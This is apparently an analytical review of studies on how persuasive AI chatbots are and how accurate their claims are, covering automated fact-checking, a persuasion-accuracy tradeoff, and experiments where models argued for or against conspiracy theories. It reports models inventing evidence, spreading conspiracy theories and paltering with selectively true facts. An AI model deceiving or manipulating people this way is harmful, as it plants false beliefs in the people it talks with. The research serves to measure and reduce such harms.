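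A conversation without any claims has no accuracy share, so it drops out of the analysis. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr lost only 52 of 1,500 conversations this way, but their chatbot always used the information prompt. The 2025 study probably lost a larger proportion under prompts that produced few claims. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but the prompt affects which conversations contain a claim, so comparisons between prompts are less reliable. With deep canvassing, for example, the remaining conversations may be mostly ones where the participant asked for facts.

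### Scores of exactly 50

The instructions for scoring claims had no "can't tell" option, and a score of 50 may have served that purpose. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr repeated the procedure on 12,681 claims by GPT-5.6, 545 claims scored 50 or lower. Of these, 284 scored 50 and 241 scored 0, while only 12 scored between 21 and 49. They call the 50s borderline cases. Many of these may be claims for which the search found no clear evidence. Excluding all the 50s would cut the inaccurate share from 4.3% to 2.1%.

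"Inaccurate" in these studies therefore probably includes many claims that are unsupported rather than false. Hackenburg and colleagues found the same patterns when they averaged the raw scores instead of using the cutoff, so their conclusions don't depend on whether a 50 counts as accurate. But an unverifiable claim that scores 50 also lowers the average, so this check can't separate false claims from unverifiable ones.

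### Comparison with professional fact-checkers

The two professional fact-checkers who counted claims in 198 messages also rated the accuracy of those claims from 0 to 100. Across messages, their average rating correlated at 0.84 with the scoring model's rating (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88).

An average of two people's ratings is usually less noisy than one person's, so the separate correlations are a fairer test. The model's correlation was 0.69 with one fact-checker and 0.84 with the other, while the fact-checkers' correlation with each other was 0.67. The model therefore agreed with each fact-checker at least as well as they agreed with each other. However, the fact-checkers often disagreed, so their ratings are an imperfect standard.

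The scoring model's ratings can also correlate highly with the professionals' ratings and still be far from them. Suppose the professionals rate four messages 90, 80, 70 and 60, and the model rates them 65, 55, 45 and 35. The correlation is perfect, but the professionals put all four messages above 50 and the model puts only two there. A figure such as "81% of claims were accurate" depends on the level of the scores. Comparisons between persuading models are safer, as long as the scoring model is about equally strict with all of them.

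The validation can't show whether it was, because all 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The information prompt reduced measured accuracy much more in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, but nobody compared those models' claim scores with human ratings. The researchers also spread the messages evenly from low to high accuracy, which probably inflated this correlation, as it did the one for claim counts.

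OpenAI's models extracted and scored all the claims, and OpenAI also made several of the persuading models. Models from one company may make the same factual errors, so the scoring model could rate a false claim as accurate. Web search should catch some of these errors. The scores show no obvious bias toward OpenAI's models, since more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were rated inaccurate in the second experiment. According to *GauntletScore*, most automated fact-checkers return the judgment of a single model. Rescoring a sample of claims with another company's model would be a fairly inexpensive way to look for shared errors.

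### How reliable automated fact-checking is

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the 2025 study's scoring model and 14 others on claims that the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer "not enough information".

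| Model | Same label as PolitiFact (6,137 claims) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 27% |
| o1, a reasoning model, without search | 42% |
| GPT-4o with search | 77% |
| GPT-4o with search and summaries of PolitiFact articles | 92% |

Search helped GPT-4o a great deal, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search than without it and almost never cited a web page.

The 77% figure may overstate how well the scoring model did in the persuasion experiments. In 46% of its checks, it linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim it was checking, so it could often look up the answer. Few claims that a chatbot makes in conversation have a published verdict.

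The PolitiFact test was harder in other ways. Choosing "mostly true" instead of "true" counted as an error, but a difference that small would rarely move a score across 50. PolitiFact also tends to check disputed statements, and it had rated 45% of these claims "false" or "pants on fire". The test therefore doesn't show what share of the 2025 study's scores were wrong.

The 92% result is better evidence that models can find and use an existing fact-check than that they can weigh evidence themselves, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and a model could score well by copying it. DeVerna and colleagues conclude instead that models mainly lack the right evidence, and can judge claims well once they have it.

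The models were also bad at recognizing when they lacked evidence. They typically answered "not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims, and often gave a verdict even when the database search had not found the relevant summary. If the scoring model behaves similarly, some of its confident scores in the persuasion studies may rest on little evidence.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which covers 61,500 fact-checked claims in 30 languages, warns that tests on English political claims may make models look more reliable than they are. Performance varies considerably by topic as well as language. The conversations in the 2025 persuasion study were in English, but checking them often required British statistics and news, which an American test hardly covers.

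### How scoring errors could affect the results

Scoring errors can hide a real difference in accuracy between two prompts or create a false one. If each claim is either accurate or inaccurate, then

measured accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p is the true share of accurate claims, a is the share of accurate claims that the scoring model rejects, and b is the share of inaccurate claims that it accepts.

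Suppose that a and b are both 10% for every prompt. If true accuracy falls from 90% under one prompt to 70% under another, measured accuracy falls from 82% to 66%. The measured gap is 16 points instead of 20, so even error rates that are the same for both prompts make the difference look smaller.

If error rates differ between prompts, measured accuracy can differ even when true accuracy is the same. The information prompt asks for facts that the user probably hasn't heard, and obscure facts may be harder to confirm online. Suppose that true accuracy is 90% under both prompts and that 10% of false claims are rated accurate (b), but the share of true claims rated inaccurate (a) rises from 5% under the plain prompt to 15% under the information prompt. Measured accuracy then falls from 86.5% to 77.5%.

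An error of this kind would have to be large to explain the biggest results. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a measured accuracy of 62% under the information prompt and 78% under the others. If its true accuracy were 90% under every prompt, the share of accurate claims that the scoring model wrongly rejected would have to be about 18 percentage points higher under the information prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the same scoring model rated 96% of GPT-5.6's claims accurate under the information prompt. This makes such an error less likely, because it shows that an argument full of facts doesn't automatically score badly. But they checked these claims in August 2026, more than a year after the original study, and the web may have contained better evidence by then.

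### What the scores leave out

PolitiFact's labels account for omissions. A statement can be "mostly false" if it contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. In the 2025 study, the scoring model was told only to rate a claim's "overall veracity". It might still have given a misleading claim a lower score, but it received each claim without the surrounding argument.

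The same claim can be fair in one argument and misleading in another. For example, "Britain has halved its emissions since 1990" is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that large cuts are possible. It is misleading as an answer to someone who asks how much climate damage British shopping does, because it leaves out emissions from making imported goods. The extracted claim would be the same in both cases, so its score probably would be too.

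Framing has a similar effect. If net zero is forecast to eliminate 340,000 of 34 million jobs, one model can write that it "puts 340,000 jobs at risk" and another that it "leaves 99% of jobs untouched". Both claims are accurate, but they leave very different impressions.

True but irrelevant claims can raise the accuracy share. If the model in the invented conversation had added five such claims about wind turbines, its share would have risen from 60% to 80%, even though the two inaccurate claims remained. The share also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A slightly wrong date counts as much as an invented death toll if both score 50 or lower.

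A model could therefore reach 100% while paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true. Researchers could detect this by quizzing participants on the relevant facts before and after the conversation. The quiz could reveal false beliefs caused by either a false statistic or a true one that left something out.

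## The tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy

Most of what the models told people in the 2025 study was accurate. Across the three experiments, 81% of claims scored above 50, and the average score was 77 out of 100. But accuracy varied widely between configurations, and several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a potential tradeoff, which could mean any of three things:

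- The more persuasive configurations in these experiments were also the less accurate ones.
- Changing a model to make it more persuasive makes it less accurate.
- No model can be both highly persuasive and highly accurate.

A comparison of existing models can support the claim that more persuasive models tend to be less accurate, but only an experiment that changes one thing at a time can show what lowers accuracy. Even if a change always lowers accuracy in today's models, it might not do so in a better model.

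### Comparing models

This table shows the share of each model's claims that were accurate, averaged over all eight prompts. The number in brackets is the model's persuasive effect in points. None of these models had persuasion training.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 40% (1.2) | – | – |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | 51% (1.7) | – | – |
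| Qwen, 4 billion | 56% (3.1) | – | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 67% (5.4) | – | – |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 71% (4.9) | – | – |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 71% (7.4) | – | – |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 74% (6.3) | – | – |
| Qwen, 72 billion, Alibaba's chat version | 82% (8.7) | – | – |
| Qwen, 110 billion, Alibaba's chat version | 83% (7.7) | – | – |
| Llama, 8 billion | 69% (5.2) | 71% (5.9) | – |
| Llama, 70 billion | 73% (8.0) | – | – |
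| Llama, 405 billion | 74% (8.7) | 77% (7.6) | – |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 83% (8.4) | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 85% (8.4) | 80% (8.6) | 89% (8.6) |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 70% (11.4) | 81% (10.5) |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | – | – | 76% (11.8) |
| Grok 3 | – | – | 69% (9.1) |

In the first experiment, the more persuasive models tended to be more accurate. Across its 13 models, the correlation between persuasive effect and accuracy was 0.93. This is partly because very small models do almost everything badly, but the correlation is still 0.70 without the three smallest. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the opposite pattern, that "the most persuasive AIs were also the least accurate".

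The Decoder's summary fits the second experiment better. GPT-4.5 was the most persuasive model and the least accurate, scoring slightly below a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop in accuracy. GPT-3.5, more than two years older, was 13 points more accurate. The results of the third experiment were mixed again. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o persuaded people most, but Grok 3 was less accurate and also less persuasive than two of its three rivals.

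Accuracy scores can be safely compared only within one experiment. GPT-4.5's accuracy rose from 70% in the second experiment to 81% in the third, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 80% to 89%, although both experiments drew on the same issues and prompts and the two models made about the same number of claims in each. The scoring may have changed, since the team checked the claims over seven weeks in spring 2025 using a model that searches the web, whose contents change. GPT-4.5 was less accurate than the older GPT-4o in both experiments, so that result is fairly solid. The finding that GPT-4.5 was no more accurate than a small Llama model comes from only one experiment.

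### Asking for more facts

Models differ in size, training and much else, so comparing them can't show what lowers accuracy. Comparing prompts is a better test, because they were assigned at random. In each cell below, the number after the arrow is the average for the information prompt, and the number before it is the average for all other prompts. The averages include conversations in which a reward model picked the replies.

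| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), second experiment | 2.8 → 11.6 | 82% → 73% | 8.2 → 9.9 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 8.0 → 21.2 | 70% → 56% | 11.0 → 14.7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), third experiment | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
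| Grok 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

In all six comparisons, models given the information prompt made more claims, were more persuasive and were less accurate. This is the 2025 study's best evidence that a change made to increase persuasion can reduce accuracy. The size of the reduction varied widely. GPT-4.5 gained 5.0 points of persuasion and lost 10 points of accuracy in the third experiment, while Grok 3 gained 2.8 points of persuasion and lost 28 points of accuracy.

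Conversations without any claims slightly complicate the comparison, because they have no accuracy share. In the third experiment, 26% of conversations under the other prompts had no claims, compared with under 1% under the information prompt. Counting inaccurate claims avoids this problem, since a conversation with no claims simply has no inaccurate ones. Multiplying the average number of claims by the inaccurate share gives a rough count:

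| Model, third experiment | Inaccurate claims, other prompts | Inaccurate claims, information prompt | Accuracy of the added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.3 | 1.7 | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 2.0 | 10.5 | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 3.5 | 19.4 | 28% |

The last column treats the information prompt as adding claims to an ordinary conversation. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the prompt added about 18 claims, about 10 of them accurate. The prompt actually changes the whole conversation, so the added claims can't be separated from the rest. Still, the calculation shows that Grok 3's extra claims were mostly inaccurate, and that the older GPT-4o could supply eight more claims with little loss of accuracy.

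### Training and size

The 2025 study also shows how accuracy changed with different kinds of training and with model size:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of Llama models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Reward model picks the replies of commercial models, third experiment | +0.80 | −0.30 (could be chance) |
| Fine-tuning Llama models on successful conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
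| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.15 | −12.53 |
| Alibaba's chat training for Qwen 72B instead of the researchers' generic training | +2.42 | +8.66 |
| Ten times more computing, with the same chat training | +1.83 | +5.02 |

The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about one point for each point of persuasion it added. In the third experiment, it made commercial models slightly more persuasive without a measurable loss of accuracy. At the Llama models' rate, a gain that small would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points, which is within the confidence interval for the actual change (−1.08 to 0.47), so the results don't rule out the same tradeoff. In the second experiment, the reward model had no clear effect on either the persuasiveness or the accuracy of commercial models.

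Fine-tuning, by contrast, improved accuracy but barely increased persuasion. This is probably because most of the training examples came from GPT-4o, which was 85% accurate in the first experiment, compared with 74% for the largest Llama model. By imitating GPT-4o, the Llama models may have learned to make safer claims. They also made slightly more claims after fine-tuning (0.42 more per conversation), so making more claims doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

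The largest difference in the table is between the two versions of GPT-4o, where the more persuasive version is less accurate, consistent with a tradeoff. Alibaba's training of Qwen made the model both more persuasive and more accurate. Companies' post-training can therefore improve persuasion and accuracy together or improve one at the expense of the other.

Larger models also did better on both measures, although most of the improvement in accuracy came among the smaller models. Among models with the researchers' own chat training, accuracy rose from 40% at half a billion parameters to 71% at 14 billion, but was only 74% at 405 billion. For commercial models, accuracy fell by an estimated 2.6 points per tenfold increase in computing, but the interval, from −9.8 to 4.5, is too wide to tell whether larger commercial models are more or less accurate.

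Some methods of making a model more persuasive also make it less accurate, but not all do. The tradeoff holds for the information prompt, the reward model used with Llama, and whatever OpenAI changed in GPT-4o. Unfortunately, of these methods, prompting also takes the fewest resources, and the information prompt was the most effective prompt tested.

### True and false claims in one conversation

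The 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to estimate the combined effect of every method contained far more claims than average, and a larger share of those claims were inaccurate:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate share | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims | 5.6 × 0.16 = 0.9 | 22.5 × 0.30 = 6.8 |
| Accurate claims | 5.6 × 0.84 = 4.7 | 22.5 × 0.70 = 15.8 |

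The average of 16% is lower than the study's overall figure of 19%, probably because this analysis leaves out the first conversation of the first experiment, which included the weakest models. The counts are approximate, and the true number of inaccurate claims would be somewhat higher if the conversations with the most claims were also the least accurate, as the results for prompts suggest.

GPT-4.5 with the information prompt was about as persuasive, and its figures in the third experiment were similar. It made 22.3 claims per conversation, and 28% of them were inaccurate.

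The most persuasive conversations contain more than three times as many true claims as the average one and over seven times as many false ones. A listener who believed every claim would gain about 11 more true beliefs and 6 more false ones from one of the most persuasive conversations than from an average one. They would be better off overall unless a false belief does about twice as much harm as a true one does good.

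That calculation makes the model look better than it should. The listener will already know some of the true claims, and nearly all will favor one side. A person could learn 15 true facts in favor of net zero and still understand little of the case against it. However, some claims counted as inaccurate may be true but hard to verify.

A listener who remembers only three claims, chosen at random, has a 41% chance (1 − 0.84³) of remembering at least one inaccurate claim after an average conversation and a 66% chance (1 − 0.70³) after one of the most persuasive. The same probabilities apply to a skeptic who looks up three claims at random. The skeptic is more likely to find an error when the model is more persuasive, but has many more claims to check before trusting the rest.

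### Why accuracy falls

The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the study's authors work, suggests in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models may run out of reliable facts. A model arguing for net zero can begin with well-known figures on emissions and the cost of wind power, but by its twentieth claim it may resort to citing obscure studies inaccurately or inventing something plausible. The institute also cautions that the lower accuracy doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

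The results for the information prompt in the third experiment fit this explanation well. Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose, from 84% at 11 claims to 72% at 22, 62% at 28 and 45% at 35. But each figure comes from a different model, so another difference between the models could explain the drop.

The number of claims doesn't seem to explain all of the difference in accuracy. With the information prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation and was 84% accurate. With the other prompts, the March 2025 version made 9.4 and was 78% accurate, even though nobody had asked it for unfamiliar facts. If the two versions have the same size and pre-training, as the researchers believe, they should know about the same number of facts and run out of them at about the same point. About half of the 12.5-point difference between the versions remains when they make similar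 numbers of claims.

A comparison of model sizes supports the same conclusion. Grok 3 was less accurate than either version of GPT-4o, with or without the information prompt, even though it took about 12 times as much computing to pre-train, by the study's estimates. A larger model would normally know more and run out of facts later.

The rest of the difference may come from the companies' post-training. A company that rewards a chatbot for sounding helpful, detailed or confident might unintentionally train it to make unsupported claims. This would explain how GPT-3.5 could be more accurate than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to test the idea. Post-training can also make a model more accurate when it is persuading, as Alibaba's did with Qwen.

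The instruction to persuade is a less likely cause of the lower accuracy with the information prompt, because every persuading model received that instruction, whichever strategy followed. The instruction could still have lowered accuracy with every prompt, but the 2025 study had no comparison group of models that discussed the same issues without trying to persuade, so this possibility can't be ruled out.

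Researchers could test these explanations further with claims they have already scored for accuracy. If models run out of facts, their claims should become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and accuracy should fall faster on obscure issues than on well-studied ones such as the minimum wage. If post-training is mainly responsible, a model should be about as inaccurate in its first message as in its last.

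### Whether a model can be both persuasive and accurate

The claim that no model can be both persuasive and accurate covers every possible configuration, including ones nobody has built. Let F(p) be the highest accuracy any configuration can reach while moving opinions by at least p points. F cannot rise as p increases, because any configuration that moves opinions by 15 points also moves them by at least 10. A strict tradeoff exists only if F falls well below 100% at high levels of persuasion.

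An experiment can show that F is at least as high as the best configuration tested, but it can't show that nothing better is possible. The eight combinations of model and prompt in the third experiment give these minimum values:

| Persuasive effect of at least | Best accuracy observed | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 points | 90% | GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts |
| 10 points | 84% | GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt |
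| 11 points | 78% | GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts |
| 15 points | 72% | GPT-4.5, information prompt |

Among these configurations, raising persuasion from 8.5 to 15 points means losing about 17 points of accuracy. But many of the others fell well short of the best available combinations of persuasion and accuracy. For example, with the information prompt, switching from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would have raised accuracy by 10 points while keeping persuasion about the same.

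The study also didn't test a truth constraint, meaning an instruction or training signal that keeps a model's claims accurate while it tries to persuade. Its results therefore show what happens when people pursue persuasion without also trying to keep the claims accurate.

Results from newer models suggest that F is higher than these figures imply. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, GPT-5.6 used the same information prompt and made about 8 claims per conversation, of which 96% were accurate, a higher share than for any configuration in the 2025 study. That is about 0.3 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made only about three more claims per conversation.

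Support for the policies also rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label or warning. The study had no control group and used easier issues, and the scoring model's search results may have changed. Even so, a strict accuracy limit near 78% is hard to reconcile with a model that moves opinions this far while making one inaccurate claim in every three conversations. It is unknown whether GPT-5.6 would stay as accurate if it made 25 or 30 claims.

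In the 2026 study, the models made about 37 claims per conversation, more than any configuration in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Since the debaters made only about 3 to 5 claims each, running out of facts is unlikely to have been their main problem, and a model that was more accurate than they were presumably also made many more claims.

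The accuracy of the most persuasive models matters most here. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. If these were among the accurate models, then a model can already be both highly persuasive and highly accurate while making many claims. If they were among the inaccurate ones, the pattern from 2025 also holds for a newer generation, though a truth constraint might still improve their accuracy without making them much less persuasive.

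Any limit probably also depends on the position the model is arguing. A model defending a policy with decades of favorable evidence has plenty of true claims to choose from, while one arguing that a failed policy succeeded will run out much sooner and must then either persuade less or make false claims.

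## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

In experiments so far, false claims have usually persuaded people, and listeners have rarely noticed that they were false. A model that runs out of true claims may therefore persuade people further by inventing more. There is less evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, except when few facts support the position being argued.

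### Cause or by-product

The more persuasive configurations in the 2025 study often made more inaccurate claims. The inaccuracy might be part of why they persuade, since an invented statistic can fit an argument better than any real one. Or it might be a by-product of asking a model for more claims than it can get right, in which case replacing the false claims with true ones wouldn't make the model less persuasive.

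Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims help persuade by telling the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would persuade better. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points, while persuasion was 0.73 points lower. The drop could be chance (p = 0.157), but a gain of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. The researchers consider this some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion.

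The test is weak because the instruction to lie barely increased the model's inaccurate claims. In a conversation with 12 claims, an increase of 2.51 percentage points is only about 0.3 extra inaccurate claims. If a true claim adds 0.30 points of persuasion and a false one adds twice as much, swapping 0.3 true claims for false ones would add 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 points, far too little for the experiment to detect. The instruction didn't help this model persuade, but that is little evidence about how well false claims persuade.

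The team also ran a regression across all their configurations, using both the number of inaccurate claims and the total number of claims to predict opinion change. Suppose that each accurate claim adds α points and each inaccurate claim adds β. With A accurate claims, F inaccurate ones and a total of T = A + F,

opinion change = αA + βF = αT + (β − α)F

The coefficient on F is therefore the extra persuasion from making a false claim instead of a true one. It wasn't significantly positive in any of the three experiments, so there is no sign that false claims persuaded more. This doesn't show that true and false claims persuade equally well, because configurations that made many claims also tended to make many false ones, and the effect of making more claims is hard to separate from the effect of making false ones.

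The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests that false claims contribute to persuasion. Across its groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of all claims accounted for 89%. If listeners had ignored the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations, and the comparison of 89% with 75% rests on few groups.

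Listeners seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Some of the inaccurate claims may have been unverifiable rather than false, which would give listeners little reason to object. But if people often caught invented statistics, the correlation should have been well above zero.

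### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test than most policy questions of whether people are easier to move toward the truth than away from it, because most policy questions have no factually correct answer. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. An automated fact-check rated 91% of their theories false and 2% true.

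Each person then talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. People typically sent four or five messages before rating their belief again. In three of the experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence for either side, while the prompt in Experiment 3 required it to be truthful.

| Model | False claims when arguing for a theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
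|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o under a truth constraint | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

"False" here means a score below 40 out of 100, so a claim that scores 50 for lack of evidence doesn't count as false. The experiments had no control group, and the table shows changes from before the conversation to after it.

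An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), appeared in January and covered only the three GPT-4o experiments, with 2,724 people. The July version added the newer models and labeled the truth-constraint experiment exploratory, whereas the January abstract described all three experiments as preregistered.

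Without the truth constraint, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. Its safeguards made little difference, since the standard version argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the prompt told it to. Very large shifts in belief were more common when it argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far toward it. This may be partly because participants' belief started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise.

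Among the newer models, those that made false claims more often were not more persuasive. Claude made false claims at less than half the rate of Gemini or Grok, yet it raised belief the most. The models differ in too many ways for this to show that the false claims didn't help, but a high rate of them clearly wasn't necessary to persuade.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 mostly did not promote a theory when prompted to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A company can evidently build a capable model that mostly refuses this task, though Claude, Gemini and Grok attempted it in 88% to 97% of conversations.

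Participants in the first two experiments also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, even though more of its claims were false. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against theories got slightly better ratings. Participants therefore didn't consistently give the less accurate AI lower ratings.

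### A truth constraint in the prompt

The third experiment repeated the second with a new prompt that told GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model argued for theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it must have had some ability to distinguish false claims from true ones. It also became less persuasive, raising belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against theories, its effect didn't measurably change.

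Part of the loss came from conversations in which GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory at all. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up making the case against. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. Together these roughly reproduce the overall result:

0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

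Costello and colleagues attribute the loss largely to the model's failure to follow the instruction to promote the theory. But by this calculation, more than half of the loss (the drop from 11.9 to 7.6) came from the model being less persuasive in conversations where it did follow the instruction.

That weaker persuasion is the clearest sign in any of these studies that false claims can cause persuasion. GPT-4o made about as many relevant, checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0, compared with 12.6, averaged over both sides), so the true claims it found in favor of the theories were apparently less convincing than the ones it had invented. When it argued against the theories, where true evidence is plentiful, avoiding invented claims did not measurably reduce persuasion. Whether inaccuracy causes persuasion or is only a by-product may therefore depend on how much real evidence a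 position has.

This comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But a difference between the groups would probably also have changed the effect of arguing against theories.

The constraint is also voluntary, so anyone who wants a chatbot to spread a conspiracy theory can leave the instruction out. Costello and colleagues present the constraint as a proof of concept.

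### Misleading people with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by several points. The remaining false claims may explain some of that increase, but belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter, close to the averages for all conversations. Theories with more real evidence behind them probably led to more accurate conversations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of accuracy. They do show that a model can promote a dubious theory without relying much on false statements.

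Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot arguing that NASA faked the first Moon landing could point out that NASA erased its original tapes of the event, and that the flag seems to wave in the footage although the Moon has almost no air. Both statements are true, but the chatbot would leave out that copies of the television broadcast survive, and that the flag moved because astronauts were handling its pole.

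A rule against false statements applies to each claim separately, but a listener's belief also depends on which claims the model chose. Suppose someone thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being true and then hears five true facts, each of which seems 1.5 times as likely if the theory is true. Under Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, a probability of 88%. But a model that searches for suggestive facts could find five for many false theories, so finding them is weak evidence for this one. A listener who doesn't account for that selection can end up believing something false, even if they reason carefully and every statement they heard was true.

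Conversely, in the first experiment, conversations moved people toward the truth on average even though 11.8% of the claims made against conspiracy theories were false. The accuracy of individual claims and the accuracy of the resulting belief are separate outcomes, so a rule enforced through a prompt or training could improve one without improving the other.

Forbidding misleading statements as well would come closer to protecting beliefs, but it is hard to say which statements are misleading. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had two people code persuasive conversations. Their agreement on whether a conversation contained misleading statements was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the lowest of any category they coded.

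Persuaders in those experiments were free to lie, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones. A rule against lying may therefore lead persuaders to replace some lies with paltering (misleading people with true statements), which fact-checkers find harder to catch.

### Corrections and social media posts

After every conversation that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the participant was given invented evidence, then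 fell to 10% after the correction.

These conditions were close to ideal for a correction, because it came within minutes and the second chatbot had the whole transcript. A voter misled by a campaign's chatbot may never see a correction, or may see one only after voting.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Models had a clearly larger effect on these posts when they argued for the truth. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share who would post in its favor rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini's effect was smaller.

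The difference in posting is much larger than the difference in belief. People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The experiment measured only intentions to post. If real posts follow the same pattern, false AI arguments may spread less than their effect on private beliefs would suggest.

### When the truth has an advantage

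If false arguments are harder to defend, a conversation should give people a chance to expose them. Jones and colleagues tested this with questions that have a correct answer, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants answered 30 questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, that argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right.

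The researchers pooled four experiments, looking only at conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant and its earlier record couldn't affect the comparison. The models won people over 81% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. Most of this advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers' statistical model predicts the following success rates:

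| Participant's initial confidence | Model argues a wrong answer against a right one | Model argues a right answer against a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |

People who are confident and right may know enough to see where an argument fails, knowledge that unsure people mostly lack. But confidence alone is poor protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise in the subject didn't make people harder to persuade either.

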